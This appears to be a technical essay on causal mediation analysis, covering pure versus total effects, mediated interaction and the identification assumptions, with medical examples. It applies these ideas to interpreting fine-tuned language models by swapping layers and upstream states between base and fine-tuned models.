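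The daily aspirin user needs aspirin, but the drug doesn't change how much this patient takes, so none of the drug's effect passes through the mediator. The disputed case is the patient who takes aspirin only for the headache and needs both the drug and aspirin to recover. That patient's recovery counts toward both the total direct effect and the total indirect effect, but toward neither pure effect.

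The reference interaction is zero if the untreated mediator already has the reference value, M(0) = m*, or if the treatment has the same direct effect at M(0) and m*.

### What mediated interaction looks like

Mediated interaction is the hardest of the four components to picture. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, explain it with the difference between reversible and irreversible damage. Acid reflux inflames the esophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer. In their simplified account, the inflammation heals if the reflux stops, so it leads to cancer only while the reflux continues. This is mediated interaction because the reflux causes the inflammation and must also continue for the inflammation to do lasting harm. An example of pure mediation is high radiation exposure, which can permanently damage the gonads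 and so cause infertility even after the exposure has ended. They expect many diseases to involve both, possibly with mediated interaction at low exposure and pure mediation at high exposure.

Their clearest example is the clownfish. All clownfish are born male, and in each group one adult becomes female. With the group of males as the treatment, the female as the mediator, and offspring as the outcome, the whole effect is mediated interaction, because offspring require both a male and the female, and there would be no female without the males.

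Prion diseases are a less clear-cut case. The first misfolded protein is a template that makes other unstable proteins misfold, and the chain reaction leads to dementia. The unstable proteins are the treatment and the first one to misfold is the mediator, so the treatment supplies both the template and the proteins it converts. Ikram and VanderWeele concede that the first misfolded protein might kill a few cells by itself, which would be pure mediation, and that a misfolded protein from outside the body could start the chain reaction, which would be a reference interaction.

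*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* recounts a similar example from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and the two then act together against a disease. Neither the drug nor the activated protein works alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero, although the total effect is not.

Fine-tuning could produce the same pattern. In the imaginary JSON model, layer 5's mark resembles the irreversible damage, because it raises the margin even when the later layers have their base weights. Suppose instead that no base layer could read the mark and that fine-tuning also trained layer 20 to read it. Updating either layer alone would leave the margin unchanged, so an analyst who added up the two separate effects would conclude that fine-tuning had not changed the margin.

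### One name for two indirect effects

Robins and Greenland used "pure" and "total," while Pearl preferred "natural," to contrast with "controlled." Pearl's natural indirect effect keeps the treatment off and sets the mediator to the value it would have under treatment, so it is the same as Robins and Greenland's pure indirect effect.

Other authors use "natural indirect effect" for the total indirect effect. Steen and Vansteelandt define it as Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)), and so do Gao and colleagues. *The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke* obtains the same quantity by adding the mediated interaction to the pure indirect effect. This usage is convenient because the natural direct effect is normally the pure one, so the two add up to the total effect. A definition in words may not show which version an author means. For example, *Causal mediation analysis*, an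 introduction for practitioners, describes the natural indirect effect as the effect that passes through the mediator, which fits both. Daniel and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by writing "pure natural" and "total natural."

The conflict carried over into research on language models. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the framework to the field with a study of gender bias, mainly in versions of GPT-2. In its worked example, the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4% after "The nurse said that", a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. Vig and colleagues measured the total effect as the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. The logarithm of the ratio is the margin of "he" over "she", so the edit raised this margin by about 4.5 logits.

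The treatment in this study is an edit to the input, and the mediators are neurons or attention heads inside one model with fixed weights. For the indirect effect, Vig and colleagues kept the original prompt and set the mediator to its value from the edited prompt. For the direct effect, they edited the prompt and held the mediator at its original value. Both are pure effects in Pearl's sense. They found much of the bias in a few components. On one set of sentences that test how a model interprets pronouns, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small had as much effect as changing all of them.

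Ban, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis*, applied the framework to a question of meaning. "Mia and Lin laughed" implies that Mia laughed, but "Mia and Lin pushed a rock" could describe a joint effort, so it is less clear that Mia pushed a rock by herself. Their treatment swaps the first kind of predicate for the second, and their outcome is the odds that a model rejects the inference. To measure the indirect effect, they start from the swapped sentence and return the mediator to its unswapped value. This is the total indirect effect, though they call it the natural one. They report it as the logarithm of an odds ratio, so that

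log(Y(1, M(1)) / Y(1, M(0))) + log(Y(1, M(0)) / Y(0, M(0))) = log(Y(1, M(1)) / Y(0, M(0)))

The middle quantity, Y(1, M(0)), cancels, so the two effects add up to the overall effect. This works because one is a total effect and the other a pure one. Two pure effects would leave out the interaction, even on the logarithmic scale. Ban and colleagues note that the pair used by Vig and colleagues is guaranteed to add up only in linear models, which they consider a potential shortcoming for neural networks.

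| Work | What it calls the natural indirect effect | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl | Y(0, M(1)) compared with Y(0, M(0)) | Pure |
| Vig and colleagues | Y(0, M(1)) compared with Y(0, M(0)) | Pure |
| Steen and Vansteelandt | Y(1, M(1)) compared with Y(1, M(0)) | Total |
| Gao and colleagues | Y(1, M(1)) compared with Y(1, M(0)) | Total |
| Ban and colleagues | Y(1, M(1)) compared with Y(1, M(0)) | Total |

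The choice between pure and total effects can reverse a conclusion. Suppose that either of two changes is enough to produce a behavior, so that the margin is 3 with neither change and 6 with one or both. Each pure effect is then 3, which makes each route appear to account for the whole change, while each total effect is 0, which makes neither route appear to matter. If the behavior needs both changes, the pure effects are 0 and the total effects are 3. A reader who finds "natural indirect effect" or "NIE" in a paper should therefore check the formula or the description of the runs. Inserting a treated mediator into an untreated run measures the pure effect, and restoring the untreated mediator in a treated run measures the total effect.

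### Framing A: one layer's weight change as the treatment

Vig and colleagues compared two inputs to one model. To explain what fine-tuning changed, we instead compare the original and fine-tuned models on the same input, so the treatment has to be a change in weights. We can set this up in two useful ways, which give different meanings to "direct" and "indirect."

In framing A, the treatment is the weight change of a single layer, and the mediators are the writes of all later layers, whose weights stay the same throughout. The question is how the effect of the weight change reaches the output. Daniel and colleagues explain that an analyst can treat several mediators as one block, so that the direct effect bypasses all of them and the indirect effect passes through at least one. Separating the mediators' individual contributions is much harder, since even two mediators in sequence allow 24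 decompositions.

In the two-layer example, let layer 1's weight change be the treatment and layer 2's write the mediator, with layer 2 at its base weight. Layer 1's new weight raises the stream after layer 1 from 2 to 3. Layer 2 reacts by writing 1.5 instead of 1. The output is the sum of the stream and layer 2's write, which gives

Y(0, M(0)) = 2 + 1 = 3

Y(1, M(0)) = 3 + 1 = 4

Y(0, M(1)) = 2 + 1.5 = 3.5

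Y(1, M(1)) = 3 + 1.5 = 4.5

As in the earlier breakdown, layer 1's full effect of 1.5 is a direct effect of 1 plus an indirect effect of 0.5. The mediated interaction is zero, so the pure and total versions of each effect are equal. It is zero because later layers add their writes to the residual stream, so a change in layer 1's write shifts the final stream by the same amount whatever values those later writes are held at. In a real transformer, the final normalization can create an interaction. Choosing just one later layer as the mediator can also create one, because the layers after it respond to the treated layer and the mediator together.

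Framing A also requires choosing the weights of the other layers. If layer 2 has its fine-tuned weight, layer 1's direct effect is still 1, but layer 2's write now rises from 2 to 3. The indirect effect becomes 1 and the full effect 2.

In the original JSON model, layer 5's weight change has no direct effect. It writes a mark at the position of the JSON request, but the logits for the first response token depend only on the final stream at the prompt's last position, so the whole effect has to pass through later layers.

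### Framing B: the whole fine-tune as the treatment

In framing B, the treatment is the entire fine-tune, and the mediator is the upstream state, which is the residual stream at a chosen boundary. Fine-tuning affects the output indirectly by changing the early layers and thereby the upstream state, and directly by changing how the late stack (all the layers after the boundary) processes a given upstream state. Y(a, M(a')) is now the margin when the late stack has the weights of model a and receives the upstream state of model a', where 0 is the base model and 1 is the fine-tuned model.

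The upstream state has to include every token position. If the mediator were only the stream at the last position, changes that the early layers made at other positions could still reach the late stack through attention, and the analysis would wrongly attribute their effects to the late stack's new weights.

With the boundary between the two layers of the example, the upstream state is 2 in the base model and 3 in the fine-tuned model. Layer 2 is the whole late stack. It turns an upstream state m into an output of 1.5m with its base weight and 2m with its fine-tuned weight. The effects are

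| Effect | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 6 − 3 | 3 |
| Pure direct effect | 4 − 3 | 1 |
| Pure indirect effect | 4.5 − 3 | 1.5 |
| Mediated interaction | 6 − 4 − 4.5 + 3 | 0.5 |
| Total indirect effect | 6 − 4 | 2 |
| Total direct effect | 6 − 4.5 | 1.5 |

Steen and Vansteelandt express such results in a single equation, which here becomes

Y(a, M(a')) = 3 + 1a + 1.5a' + 0.5aa'

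The coefficient of a is the pure direct effect, the coefficient of a' is the pure indirect effect, and the coefficient of their product is the mediated interaction. Setting a and a' to 0 or 1 reproduces all four outputs.

The pure direct effect is the change in behavior from running the new late stack on the base model's upstream state. Zhou's result for OpenMath2 was an effect of this kind. The pure indirect effect is the change from running the old late stack on the new upstream state. The mediated interaction is how much more the new late stack responds to the upstream change than the old one does. The pure effects are gains from updating one side of the base model, and the total effects are losses from reverting one side of the fine-tuned model.

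Because of the naming conflict, two correct calculations of the "natural indirect effect" through the upstream state give different results here. Pearl's definition gives 1.5 of the 3 points, or half of the total effect, while the definition used by Ban and colleagues gives 2 points, or two-thirds.

The four-way decomposition requires a reference upstream state, m*. The controlled direct effect at m* is 2m* − 1.5m* = 0.5m*, so the choice of reference determines how the pure direct effect of 1 divides:

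| Reference state m* | Controlled direct effect | Reference interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 (base model) | 1 | 0 |
| 3 (fine-tuned model) | 1.5 | −0.5 |

At m* = 0, layer 2's new weight appears to have no effect except through an interaction. This is true but uninformative, because a layer that multiplies its input outputs zero when its input is zero. For patients, no aspirin is an obvious reference value, but neither model normally produces a residual stream of zeros. The base model's upstream state on the same prompt is a more sensible reference. With this choice, the reference interaction is zero, the controlled direct effect equals the pure direct effect, and the three-way decomposition is sufficient. The reference has to be specific to each prompt, because a fixed vector, such as an average over many prompts, would generally make the reference interaction nonzero.

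### Keeping the framings apart

The split in framing B depends on which side of the boundary the change is on, regardless of how many layers the signal passes through afterward. In the original JSON model, only layer 5 changed. If the boundary is after layer 10, the late stack has its base weights, so the whole effect is indirect. If the boundary is after layer 4, the upstream state is the same in both models, so the whole effect is direct.

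In the two-layer example, framing B's indirect effects equal the full effects of layer 1's weight change in framing A, because only layer 1 is upstream. The pure indirect effect of 1.5 is the effect with layer 2 at its base weight, and the total indirect effect of 2 is the effect with layer 2 at its fine-tuned weight. In a deeper model, framing B's indirect effect would combine all the early layers without showing which of them mattered.

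The word "direct" is the most likely source of confusion. Layer 1's write goes straight to the output, so it is a direct effect in framing A, but in framing B it is part of the indirect effect because it belongs to the upstream state. Both framings happen to give a pure direct effect of 1 in this example, but that 1 comes from layer 1's new weight in framing A and from layer 2's in framing B.

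## Checking the assumptions behind the formulas

No patient experiences Y(1, M(0)), the outcome of taking the drug with an untreated patient's aspirin intake, so medical researchers have to infer its value from different patients, some treated and some not. A set of assumptions identifies an effect if, when the assumptions hold, unlimited data would determine the effect's value. Identifying direct and indirect effects requires several assumptions, some of which are impossible to check in patients. Most of them hold automatically for two models that an experimenter can run on the same prompt, but a few still apply in a different form.

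### What medical studies assume

*Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (Nguyen, Schmid and colleagues, 2022) explains the assumptions with a fictional care program for people who have both bipolar disorder and a chronic physical illness. The program teaches patients to manage their symptoms and gives them a case manager. Enrollment is the treatment, effective use of medical services after 12 months is the mediator, and quality of life after 18 months is the outcome.

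Consistency means that a treated person's observed outcome is the one the formulas assign to treatment, however that person came to receive it. Vaccination can violate this, because one person's risk of illness also depends on who else has been vaccinated. Consistency also fails if patients who choose a program fare differently than they would have if a researcher had assigned them to it.

The formulas also assume no unmeasured confounding, meaning that researchers have measured the common causes of treatment, mediator and outcome. If patients with a better quality of life are more likely to enroll, and nobody recorded their quality of life beforehand, the program will look better than it is. Randomizing enrollment solves this problem, but patients still choose how they use the services. Those who habitually look after their health may use services well and also live better for other reasons,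 which makes the services look more beneficial than they are.

The treatment must also not affect any common cause of the mediator and the outcome. A common cause that the treatment does affect is called an intermediate confounder. In the care program, symptom management is one, because improving it helps patients use medical services and also improves their lives directly. Measuring symptom management doesn't solve the problem, because Y(1, M(0)) combines the symptoms a patient would have in the program with the service use the same patient would have outside it, and no data show how the two are related.

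Positivity requires that every kind of patient has some chance of receiving each treatment and each mediator value that the formulas combine with it. The assumption fails if people with limited mobility cannot attend the group sessions, because the data then contain no treated patients of that kind. It also fails if a formula needs the outcome at a service-use score of 5 for patients who never score above 3. Researchers can at least check their data for such gaps.

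Cross-world independence is the hardest assumption to justify. It states that Y(a, m) is independent of M(a'), meaning that among otherwise similar patients, the mediator value someone would have without treatment gives no information about how they would fare with treatment at a fixed mediator value. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, describe how this could fail for knee replacement surgery, with walking speed as the mediator and quality of life as the outcome. Suppose a genetic marker damages natural knee joints and also makes surgical wounds scar. Without surgery, carriers walk slowly. With surgery, the marker no longer affects their walking, but the scars lower their quality of life. Slow walking without surgery then predicts lower quality of life after surgery. The marker does not confound walking speed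 and quality of life in either group, so a search for ordinary confounders would not detect the problem.

Andrews and Didelez also give a formula for the range of effects consistent with the data when this assumption is dropped. Suppose that half of untreated patients take aspirin and 30% of untreated patients recover. Among treated patients, 80% of those who take aspirin recover, as do 40% of those who don't. With cross-world independence, 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60% of patients would recover if they received the drug but took aspirin only if they would have done so untreated. The pure direct effect is therefore 30 percentage points. Without cross-world independence, the effect could be anything from 0 to 60 points, and a larger sample would not narrow that range.

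### Running both conditions on one prompt

Andrews and Didelez recount that Robins and Greenland described a trial that would make this assumption checkable. Researchers would observe a person under treatment, return everything to its earlier state, and then observe the same person without treatment. This is rarely possible with patients, but it is routine with models because a forward pass does not change the weights. The experimenter can run the new late stack on the base model's stored upstream state and measure Y(1, M(0)) directly instead of inferring it. In the two-layer example, its value is 4.

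Cross-world independence is then unnecessary. It also holds trivially, because M(0) and Y(1, m) are constants once the prompt and the weights are fixed, and constants are independent.

| Assumption | Why it can hold for two models | How an experiment can still break it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Fixed weights and fixed text give one output | Numerical precision or batching differs between runs |
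| No unmeasured confounding | Both models receive the same prompt, and the experimenter sets the weights and states | The experimenter compares runs on different prompts |
| No intermediate confounding | The mediator is the whole upstream state, so nothing bypasses it | The mediator is only one later layer's write |
| Positivity | The experimenter can set any weight or activation | Later layers have never met the resulting state |
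| Cross-world independence | The experimenter computes both values on one prompt | Random sampling gives the runs different tokens |

Consistency is easy to test. Inserting the base model's own upstream state back into the base model should reproduce its output, so Y(0, M(0)) = Y(0). Nguyen and colleagues list this equality, called composition, among the assumptions for patients. In code, a failure usually means a bug or a difference in numerical precision. Something like the vaccination problem can also occur in some mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialized blocks. Tokens from different prompts in a batch compete for limited space in those blocks, so one prompt's output can depend on the others.

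A researcher who only observes activations across many prompts reintroduces confounding. Suppose most requests for JSON come with programming questions. A layer that responds to code will then tend to be more active when the model writes an opening brace, even if it has no influence on the brace. Changing the layer's weights or state on a fixed prompt avoids this error.

### The recanting witness

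The intermediate confounder is one case of a more general obstacle. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, asked when experiments can determine how much of a treatment's effect travels along chosen causal paths. In their simplified example, the AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and both pneumonia and antibiotics affect survival. Suppose we want AZT's effect on survival if antibiotic use stayed as it would have been without AZT. We then have to give pneumonia the value it would have with AZT where it affects survival directly, and the value it would have without AZT where it determines antibiotic use.

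Avin and colleagues call a variable a recanting witness if the treatment reaches it along an included path and it reaches the outcome along both an included path and an excluded one. AZT can also cause headaches, which lead patients to take painkillers. If we exclude the painkillers' effect on survival, headache is not a recanting witness, because in this model headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

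When a recanting witness exists, even unlimited experiments cannot identify the effect without further assumptions, such as linearity. The proof uses two imaginary populations, each with three equally common types of patient. The witness is either 0 or 1:

| Type of patient | Population 1, untreated → treated | Population 2, untreated → treated |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| b | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
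| c | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

In both populations, the witness is 1 in two-thirds of untreated patients and one-third of treated patients, so every experiment gives the same results in both. But treatment changes the witness for everyone in population 1 but only a third of population 2. Suppose the witness affects the outcome by two routes, and the outcome is 0 only if both routes carry a 0 and a fair coin lands on 0. If one route carries the treated value and the other carries the untreated value, the outcome is never 0 in population 1. In population 2, it is 0 for half of the type c patients, which is one-sixth of the population.

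Transformers have this structure at every layer. The stream that arrives at a layer affects the output both through that layer's write and through the skip connection, which carries the stream forward unchanged. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that skip connections guarantee a recanting witness for any component whose activation an experimenter might patch. For an attention head, the other heads in the same layer provide another bypass.

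In the two-layer example, the stream after layer 1 is 2 with the old weight and 3 with the new one. To measure how much of the effect of this weight change passes through layer 2, we keep layer 2 at its base weight and give it the new value, 3, while the skip connection carries the old value, 2. The output is then 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5. If both receive the same value, the output can only be 3 or 4.5.

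In a program, the stream is an array of numbers, so the experimenter can keep both versions, sending 3 to layer 2 and 2 along the skip connection. This is impossible with a patient, who cannot have pneumonia for one purpose and not for another. The effect is 3.5 − 3 = 0.5, the indirect effect calculated earlier. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) builds a method on such interventions, which act on paths instead of whole components. We can also record both values of the witness on every prompt, which removes the ambiguity between the two populations.

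Medical researchers can avoid the conflict by studying a different effect. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) considers the effect that passes directly from the treatment to the mediator and then to the outcome, with the witness at its untreated value throughout. Estimating this effect from patient data requires positivity, no unmeasured confounding and cross-world independence, even when researchers have measured the witness. In a network, if the witness is the arriving stream and the mediator is the layer's write, this effect is the gain from updating that one layer of the base model.

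### A treatment made of separate parts

Robins and Richardson proposed separable effects to study mediation without combining values from different worlds. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser later developed the idea and illustrated it with a nicotine-free cigarette. Smoking raises blood pressure, and high blood pressure raises the risk of a heart attack. Suppose that nicotine affects heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and that the other substances in smoke do not affect blood pressure. A nicotine-free cigarette would then have the direct effect of smoking without the indirect effect through blood pressure. A trial could assign nicotine and the other substances separately, and researchers would not need to know what a smoker's blood pressure would have been without smoking.

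The argument depends on two isolation conditions. One part of the treatment must affect the outcome only through the mediator, and the other part must not affect the mediator. Chen and Lin (2025), in *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect*, apply the idea to prenatal care, which they divide into help with smoking, prevention of pre-eclampsia (a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure), and all other care. Using published estimates, they attribute a 0.7% reduction in the odds of preterm birth to help with smoking, a 54.3% reduction to other care, and a 0.06% increase, which was not statistically significant, to pre-eclampsia prevention. The underlying data record only whether care was adequate, so these figures depend on an assumed division that nobody has tested by varying the parts.

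A fine-tune's weight change already comes in parts. Each layer has its own weight change Δw_l, which an experimenter can switch on or off:

weights of layer l = w_l + s_l Δw_l, with s_l = 0 or 1

A model with 28 layers allows 2^28 combinations of base and fine-tuned layers, about 268 million. One is the base model, another is the fine-tuned model, and the rest are hybrids.

Each of these combinations is an ordinary model that someone could save and use, so the effect of switching a layer's weights is the total effect of an intervention an experimenter can carry out, like giving smokers nicotine-free cigarettes. In the two-layer example, 4.5 is the nested counterfactual Y(0, M(1)) in framing B, but it is also the output of a model with a new layer 1 and an old layer 2. A weight swap therefore needs no cross-world quantity. Some models use one matrix both to embed tokens and to compute logits.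 If fine-tuning changed that matrix, the experimenter has to make one copy for each use before treating the two uses as separate parts.

### When a separable effect is not an indirect effect

Chen and Lin object that a separable effect may not measure mediation. They apply the mediation null criterion, which requires a measure of the indirect effect to be zero if, for every individual, either the treatment doesn't change the mediator or the mediator doesn't affect the outcome. Separable effects meet this criterion if the isolation conditions hold for every individual, but can fail it if they hold only on average.

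Intermediate confounders make the objection stronger. In the prenatal care example, care reduces smoking, and smoking affects both pre-eclampsia and preterm birth. The indirect effect through pre-eclampsia should include the path from care through smoking to pre-eclampsia. But any part of the care that acts along this path also changes smoking's direct effect on preterm birth. Chen and Lin conclude that separable effects then describe what parts of the treatment do and no longer answer the original question about mediation.

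This objection does not apply to a swap at a boundary. The early layers' weights can affect the output only through the upstream state, and the late stack's weights cannot affect that state because the model computes it first. Both isolation conditions follow from the architecture, so they hold on every prompt, not just on average. The upstream state includes every token position, which rules out an intermediate confounder. The effect of the early layers' weights is therefore the indirect effect through that state, and the effect of the late stack's weights is the direct effect.

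The objection does apply when the mediator is a single later layer. Suppose that layer 5 writes the JSON mark, and layer 21 reads it but layer 20 does not. Updating layer 5 raises the margin, although the effect through layer 20 is zero. The gain from the swap therefore fails the null criterion as a measure of the effect through layer 20. No division of layer 5's weights would isolate the route through layer 20, because the stream carries the same mark both into that layer and around it. Measuring a route through one later layer requires intervening on activations. But to find out which layers' new weights matter, we want the effect of each part, whether or not it counts as mediation.

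### Hybrid states that training never produced

A failure of positivity is easier to miss in a network than in a medical study. In a medical study it leaves a gap in the data, but a network returns a number for any state we give it. Both hybrids combine weights and states that never occurred together during training. The old late stack never received the new upstream state. The late stack received the base model's upstream state at the start of fine-tuning, but it still had its old weights then.

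Suppose that reverting layer 12 lowers the JSON margin from 6 to 1. Layer 12 may have learned the format, or the later layers may be unable to process the mixed state, which would make the hybrid model worse at everything. Testing the hybrid on prompts that don't request a format would help separate these explanations. An engineer who plans to revert layer 12 will see the margin drop in either case, but also needs to know about any wider damage. For someone who wants to know where the model learned the format, any part of the drop caused by that damage is measurement error.

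Some interventions move the model further from normal operation than others. A working model at least produced the base model's state on the same prompt. Vaidvanathan and colleagues note that replacing an activation with its average over many prompts inserts a value that no input produces, so this replacement does not define a pure indirect effect or an interaction. Sending different copies of the stream to different components that read it uses two values from actual runs, but no unmodified run contains both.

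### Shared internal coordinates

Hybrid runs also assume that a given upstream state has the same meaning in both late stacks. Fine-tuning could rotate the residual stream at the boundary and adjust the late stack to match, without changing the model's behavior. The base and fine-tuned models might then both have a margin of 3, while each hybrid has a margin of 0 because its early and late layers use different coordinates. The formulas would give two pure effects of −3 and an interaction of 3 − 0 − 0 + 3 = 6, which would reflect the change of coordinates rather than a learned behavior.

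Zhou's rotation test, described earlier, found little sign of this in five pairs of models. But training could also change the coordinates without a global rotation, for example by moving a single feature to a new direction and leaving the rest alone. There is less room for such changes when the fine-tuned weights are close to the base weights, so this assumption is safer after a light fine-tune than after long further training.

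### Text that diverges

Everything so far concerns a single pass over fixed text. When a model generates its own response, each token it generates becomes input to the first layer at the next step. The late stack then affects upstream states at later steps, which violates one of the isolation conditions.

Experimenters can avoid this by measuring only the first token, or by feeding both runs the same fixed continuation, a technique called teacher forcing. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026), a paper about AI consciousness, did this while patching the residual stream between two runs of the same model. Both runs received the same six-token continuation. Its mediation score is

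1 − (difference between the runs after patching) / (difference before patching)

The best patch for each prompt had an average score of 1.000 in the Qwen, Phi, Llama and OLMo models, so it removed essentially the whole difference. However, the experiment used only four or eight prompts per model and took the highest score from a search over all layers and several positions. According to the paper, this result shows that a strong causal route exists, but not that every layer contributes equally.

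With teacher forcing, the result depends on the chosen continuation, which one of the models might never have written. Experimenters can instead let each hybrid write freely and score the finished text. This still measures the total effect of the swapped weights, but that effect can no longer be split into direct and indirect parts at the boundary, because information has passed from the late layers back to the early ones.

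### From these prompts and this checkpoint to a general claim

A deterministic run gives the effect on a single prompt without sampling error, but an average over prompts has sampling error and describes only the kind of prompt in the sample. If a layer's new weights raise the margin by 4 on half of the prompts and lower it by 4 on the other half, the average effect is 0. Medical researchers rarely see individual effects, but model experimenters can measure the effect on every prompt, so they can report the spread as well as the average.

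How researchers construct prompts can also change their conclusions. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small by pure indirect effect, and again by total indirect effect, on the task of completing a sentence with the right person's name. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.919 when the altered prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it contained no repeated name. Comparing two models on the same prompt doesn't require an altered version, but the results may be just as sensitive to the choice of prompts.

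Generalizing from one fine-tuned checkpoint to the training recipe is a larger step. Hybrid runs can establish that "this model's layer 5 raises the margin by 3", because that claim is about only two sets of weights. The claim that "training on these examples teaches layer 5 the format" covers all the runs that the recipe could produce, which differ in random seed and in the order of the examples. One checkpoint is a single sample of those runs, however many prompts the experimenter tests.

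Consistency is in question again here, because "fine-tuning on JSON examples" is not a single treatment until someone fixes the learning rate and the length of training. *Collapse, Repair, and Drift* defines its hybrids for a checkpoint after any number of training updates, so experimenters can follow a layer's contribution through one run. Zhou compared five released pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and found a positive interaction between the upstream state and the late stack in every pair. Five pairs support a broader claim than one would, but they come from different model families, so they do not show how much the result would vary if one developer repeated the same training. Measuring that variation would require fine-tuning one base model several times with different seeds and running the same hybrids on each resulting model.

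## Crossing early and late layers of the two models

Framing B compares the outputs of four forward passes on one prompt. Two passes run the base and fine-tuned models unchanged, and the other two are hybrid runs that join the early layers of one model to the late stack of the other. Zhou used these four passes to test whether the late stack's new weights work on the base model's upstream state or need the early layers that changed in the same training.

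### The procedure

Let U_B and U_F be the upstream states of the base and fine-tuned models, and L_B and L_F their late stacks. Y(U, L) is the margin when late stack L receives upstream state U.

1. Choose a boundary. Zhou fixed it at about 60% of the depth before running the combined analysis, which is layer 19 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.
2. Find a token to score. Both models receive the same raw prompt and pick their most likely next token, one step at a time, until they disagree. The fine-tuned model's choice at that point becomes the favored token, and the base model's choice becomes the comparison token.
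3. Run all four combinations of upstream state and late stack on the prompt and the text that the models agreed on, and record the four margins.
4. Compute the effect of replacing the late stack after each upstream state, and then the difference between the two effects:

Δ_B = Y(U_B, L_F) − Y(U_B, L_B)

Δ_F = Y(U_F, L_F) − Y(U_F, L_B)

C = Δ_F − Δ_B

In the two-layer example, Δ_B is 4 − 3 = 1, Δ_F is 6 − 4.5 = 1.5, and C is 0.5. If C is near zero, the new late stack has about the same effect on the base model's state as on the fine-tuned model's. The effect is larger on the fine-tuned model's state if C is positive and smaller if C is negative.

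Zhou scores the first disagreement because the models' behavior first differs there, while the text before it is still the same. In Zhou's five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, between 31% and 60% of first disagreements fell on the first generated token. Zhou stops searching after 128 tokens and drops prompts without a disagreement by then.

### Replacing the whole state

The upstream state has to come from one model at every token position, because attention lets the late layers read from all of them. How much a partial replacement would miss depends on the depth of the crossing. Laubrock (2026, *Represented but misread*) asked base and post-trained models whether negated statements were true. Several base models answered poorly even though a simple classifier could read the truth from their internal states, and post-training corrected the answers. Laubrock then exchanged internal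 states between the base and post-trained versions at selected positions. From the middle layers on, the tokens after the statement carried the correction. In earlier layers, the statement's own tokens also contributed, strongly in one of the four models traced.

A near-zero interaction from a partial crossing can be hard to interpret. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, crossed an early and a final post-training checkpoint of Olmo-3-7B on addition problems, but replaced only a short span of tokens at layer 27. In an exploratory run on 15 pairs of problems, the interaction was −0.025 nats (units of log-probability), with a 95% interval from −0.084 to 0.030. The later checkpoint's late layers may not have depended on its earlier ones, or the span may have carried too little of the state. The second explanation is at least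 as likely, because in a separate test on 64 pairs, copying an eight-token span between problems at the same layer never produced the intended answer.

The late stack also has to recompute its keys and values. An attention block computes a key and a value from the stream at each position. For later positions, the keys determine how much attention each earlier position gets, and the values supply the content retrieved from it. Text-generation software caches both to avoid recomputing them. A cached key in layer 25 was computed with one model's layer-25 weights, so a hybrid that reused the cache would mix old and new weights inside the late stack. Zhou uses the cache only to find the disagreement, then runs each hybrid over the full sequence. Laubrock cites experiments by Loos and Eberle in which exchanging caches alone transferred fine-tuned behaviors between models, so a leftover cache could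 matter a good deal.

The readout consists of the final normalization and the unembedding matrix, and fine-tuning can change both. If each late stack used its own readout, Δ_B and Δ_F would include the readout's change. Zhou uses the fine-tuned model's readout in all four runs and repeats the analysis with the base model's. The choice of readout hardly matters for the five pairs, whose average interaction is 1.68 logits with one readout and 1.70 with the other. It can matter a lot for OpenMath2, the mathematics model mentioned earlier. When Zhou scored eight further tokens on math prompts, the interaction was −4.67 with the fine-tuned readout and +1.81 with the base readout. Because all four runs share a readout, they also leave out any change fine-tuning made to it, so one of the two unmixed runs differs slightly from the model it represents.

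### The three numbers as mediation effects

Zhou does not define these quantities in the terms of mediation analysis, but they match the formulas of framing B. Writing each margin as Y(a, M(a')), with a for the late stack and a' for the early layers, gives

Δ_B = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) = pure direct effect

Δ_F = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1)) = total direct effect

C = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) + Y(0, M(0)) = mediated interaction

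The third line matches the formula for mediated interaction in Gao and colleagues term by term.

Zhou calls C the "upstream-dependence interaction," which suggests that the late stack depends on the early layers, but the formula is symmetric between the two. Swapping its two middle terms gives the effect of the new upstream state with the new late stack minus its effect with the old one, so C equally measures how much the early layers' effect depends on the late stack.

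All three numbers measure what happens when the late stack changes. The pure indirect effect, which comes from changing only the early layers, can be calculated without further runs. Leaving it out can make the late stack look more important than it is.

### State replacement and weight hybrids

An experimenter can produce each mixed output in two ways. One is to run the base model's early layers, store the upstream state, and insert it into the fine-tuned model at the boundary. The other is to build a new model with the base model's early layers and the fine-tuned model's late stack. If E_B(x) is the upstream state that the base model's early layers compute from text x, the first method feeds E_B(x) to L_F, and so does the second. Both outputs are

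L_F(E_B(x))

The two methods give the same result only if the inserted state covers every position, the late layers recompute their keys and values, both methods use the same readout, and no other information crosses the boundary. If the state is replaced only at the last position, the late layers receive one model's state there and the other model's state everywhere else. Combining whole layers from the two models cannot reproduce that mixture.

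Because of this equality, Zhou's results measure the effects of changing weights, even though the procedure moves activations. Δ_B is the effect of the late stack's fine-tuned weights in a model that keeps the base model's early layers. A single-model activation patch does not support such a claim, since it changes no weights.

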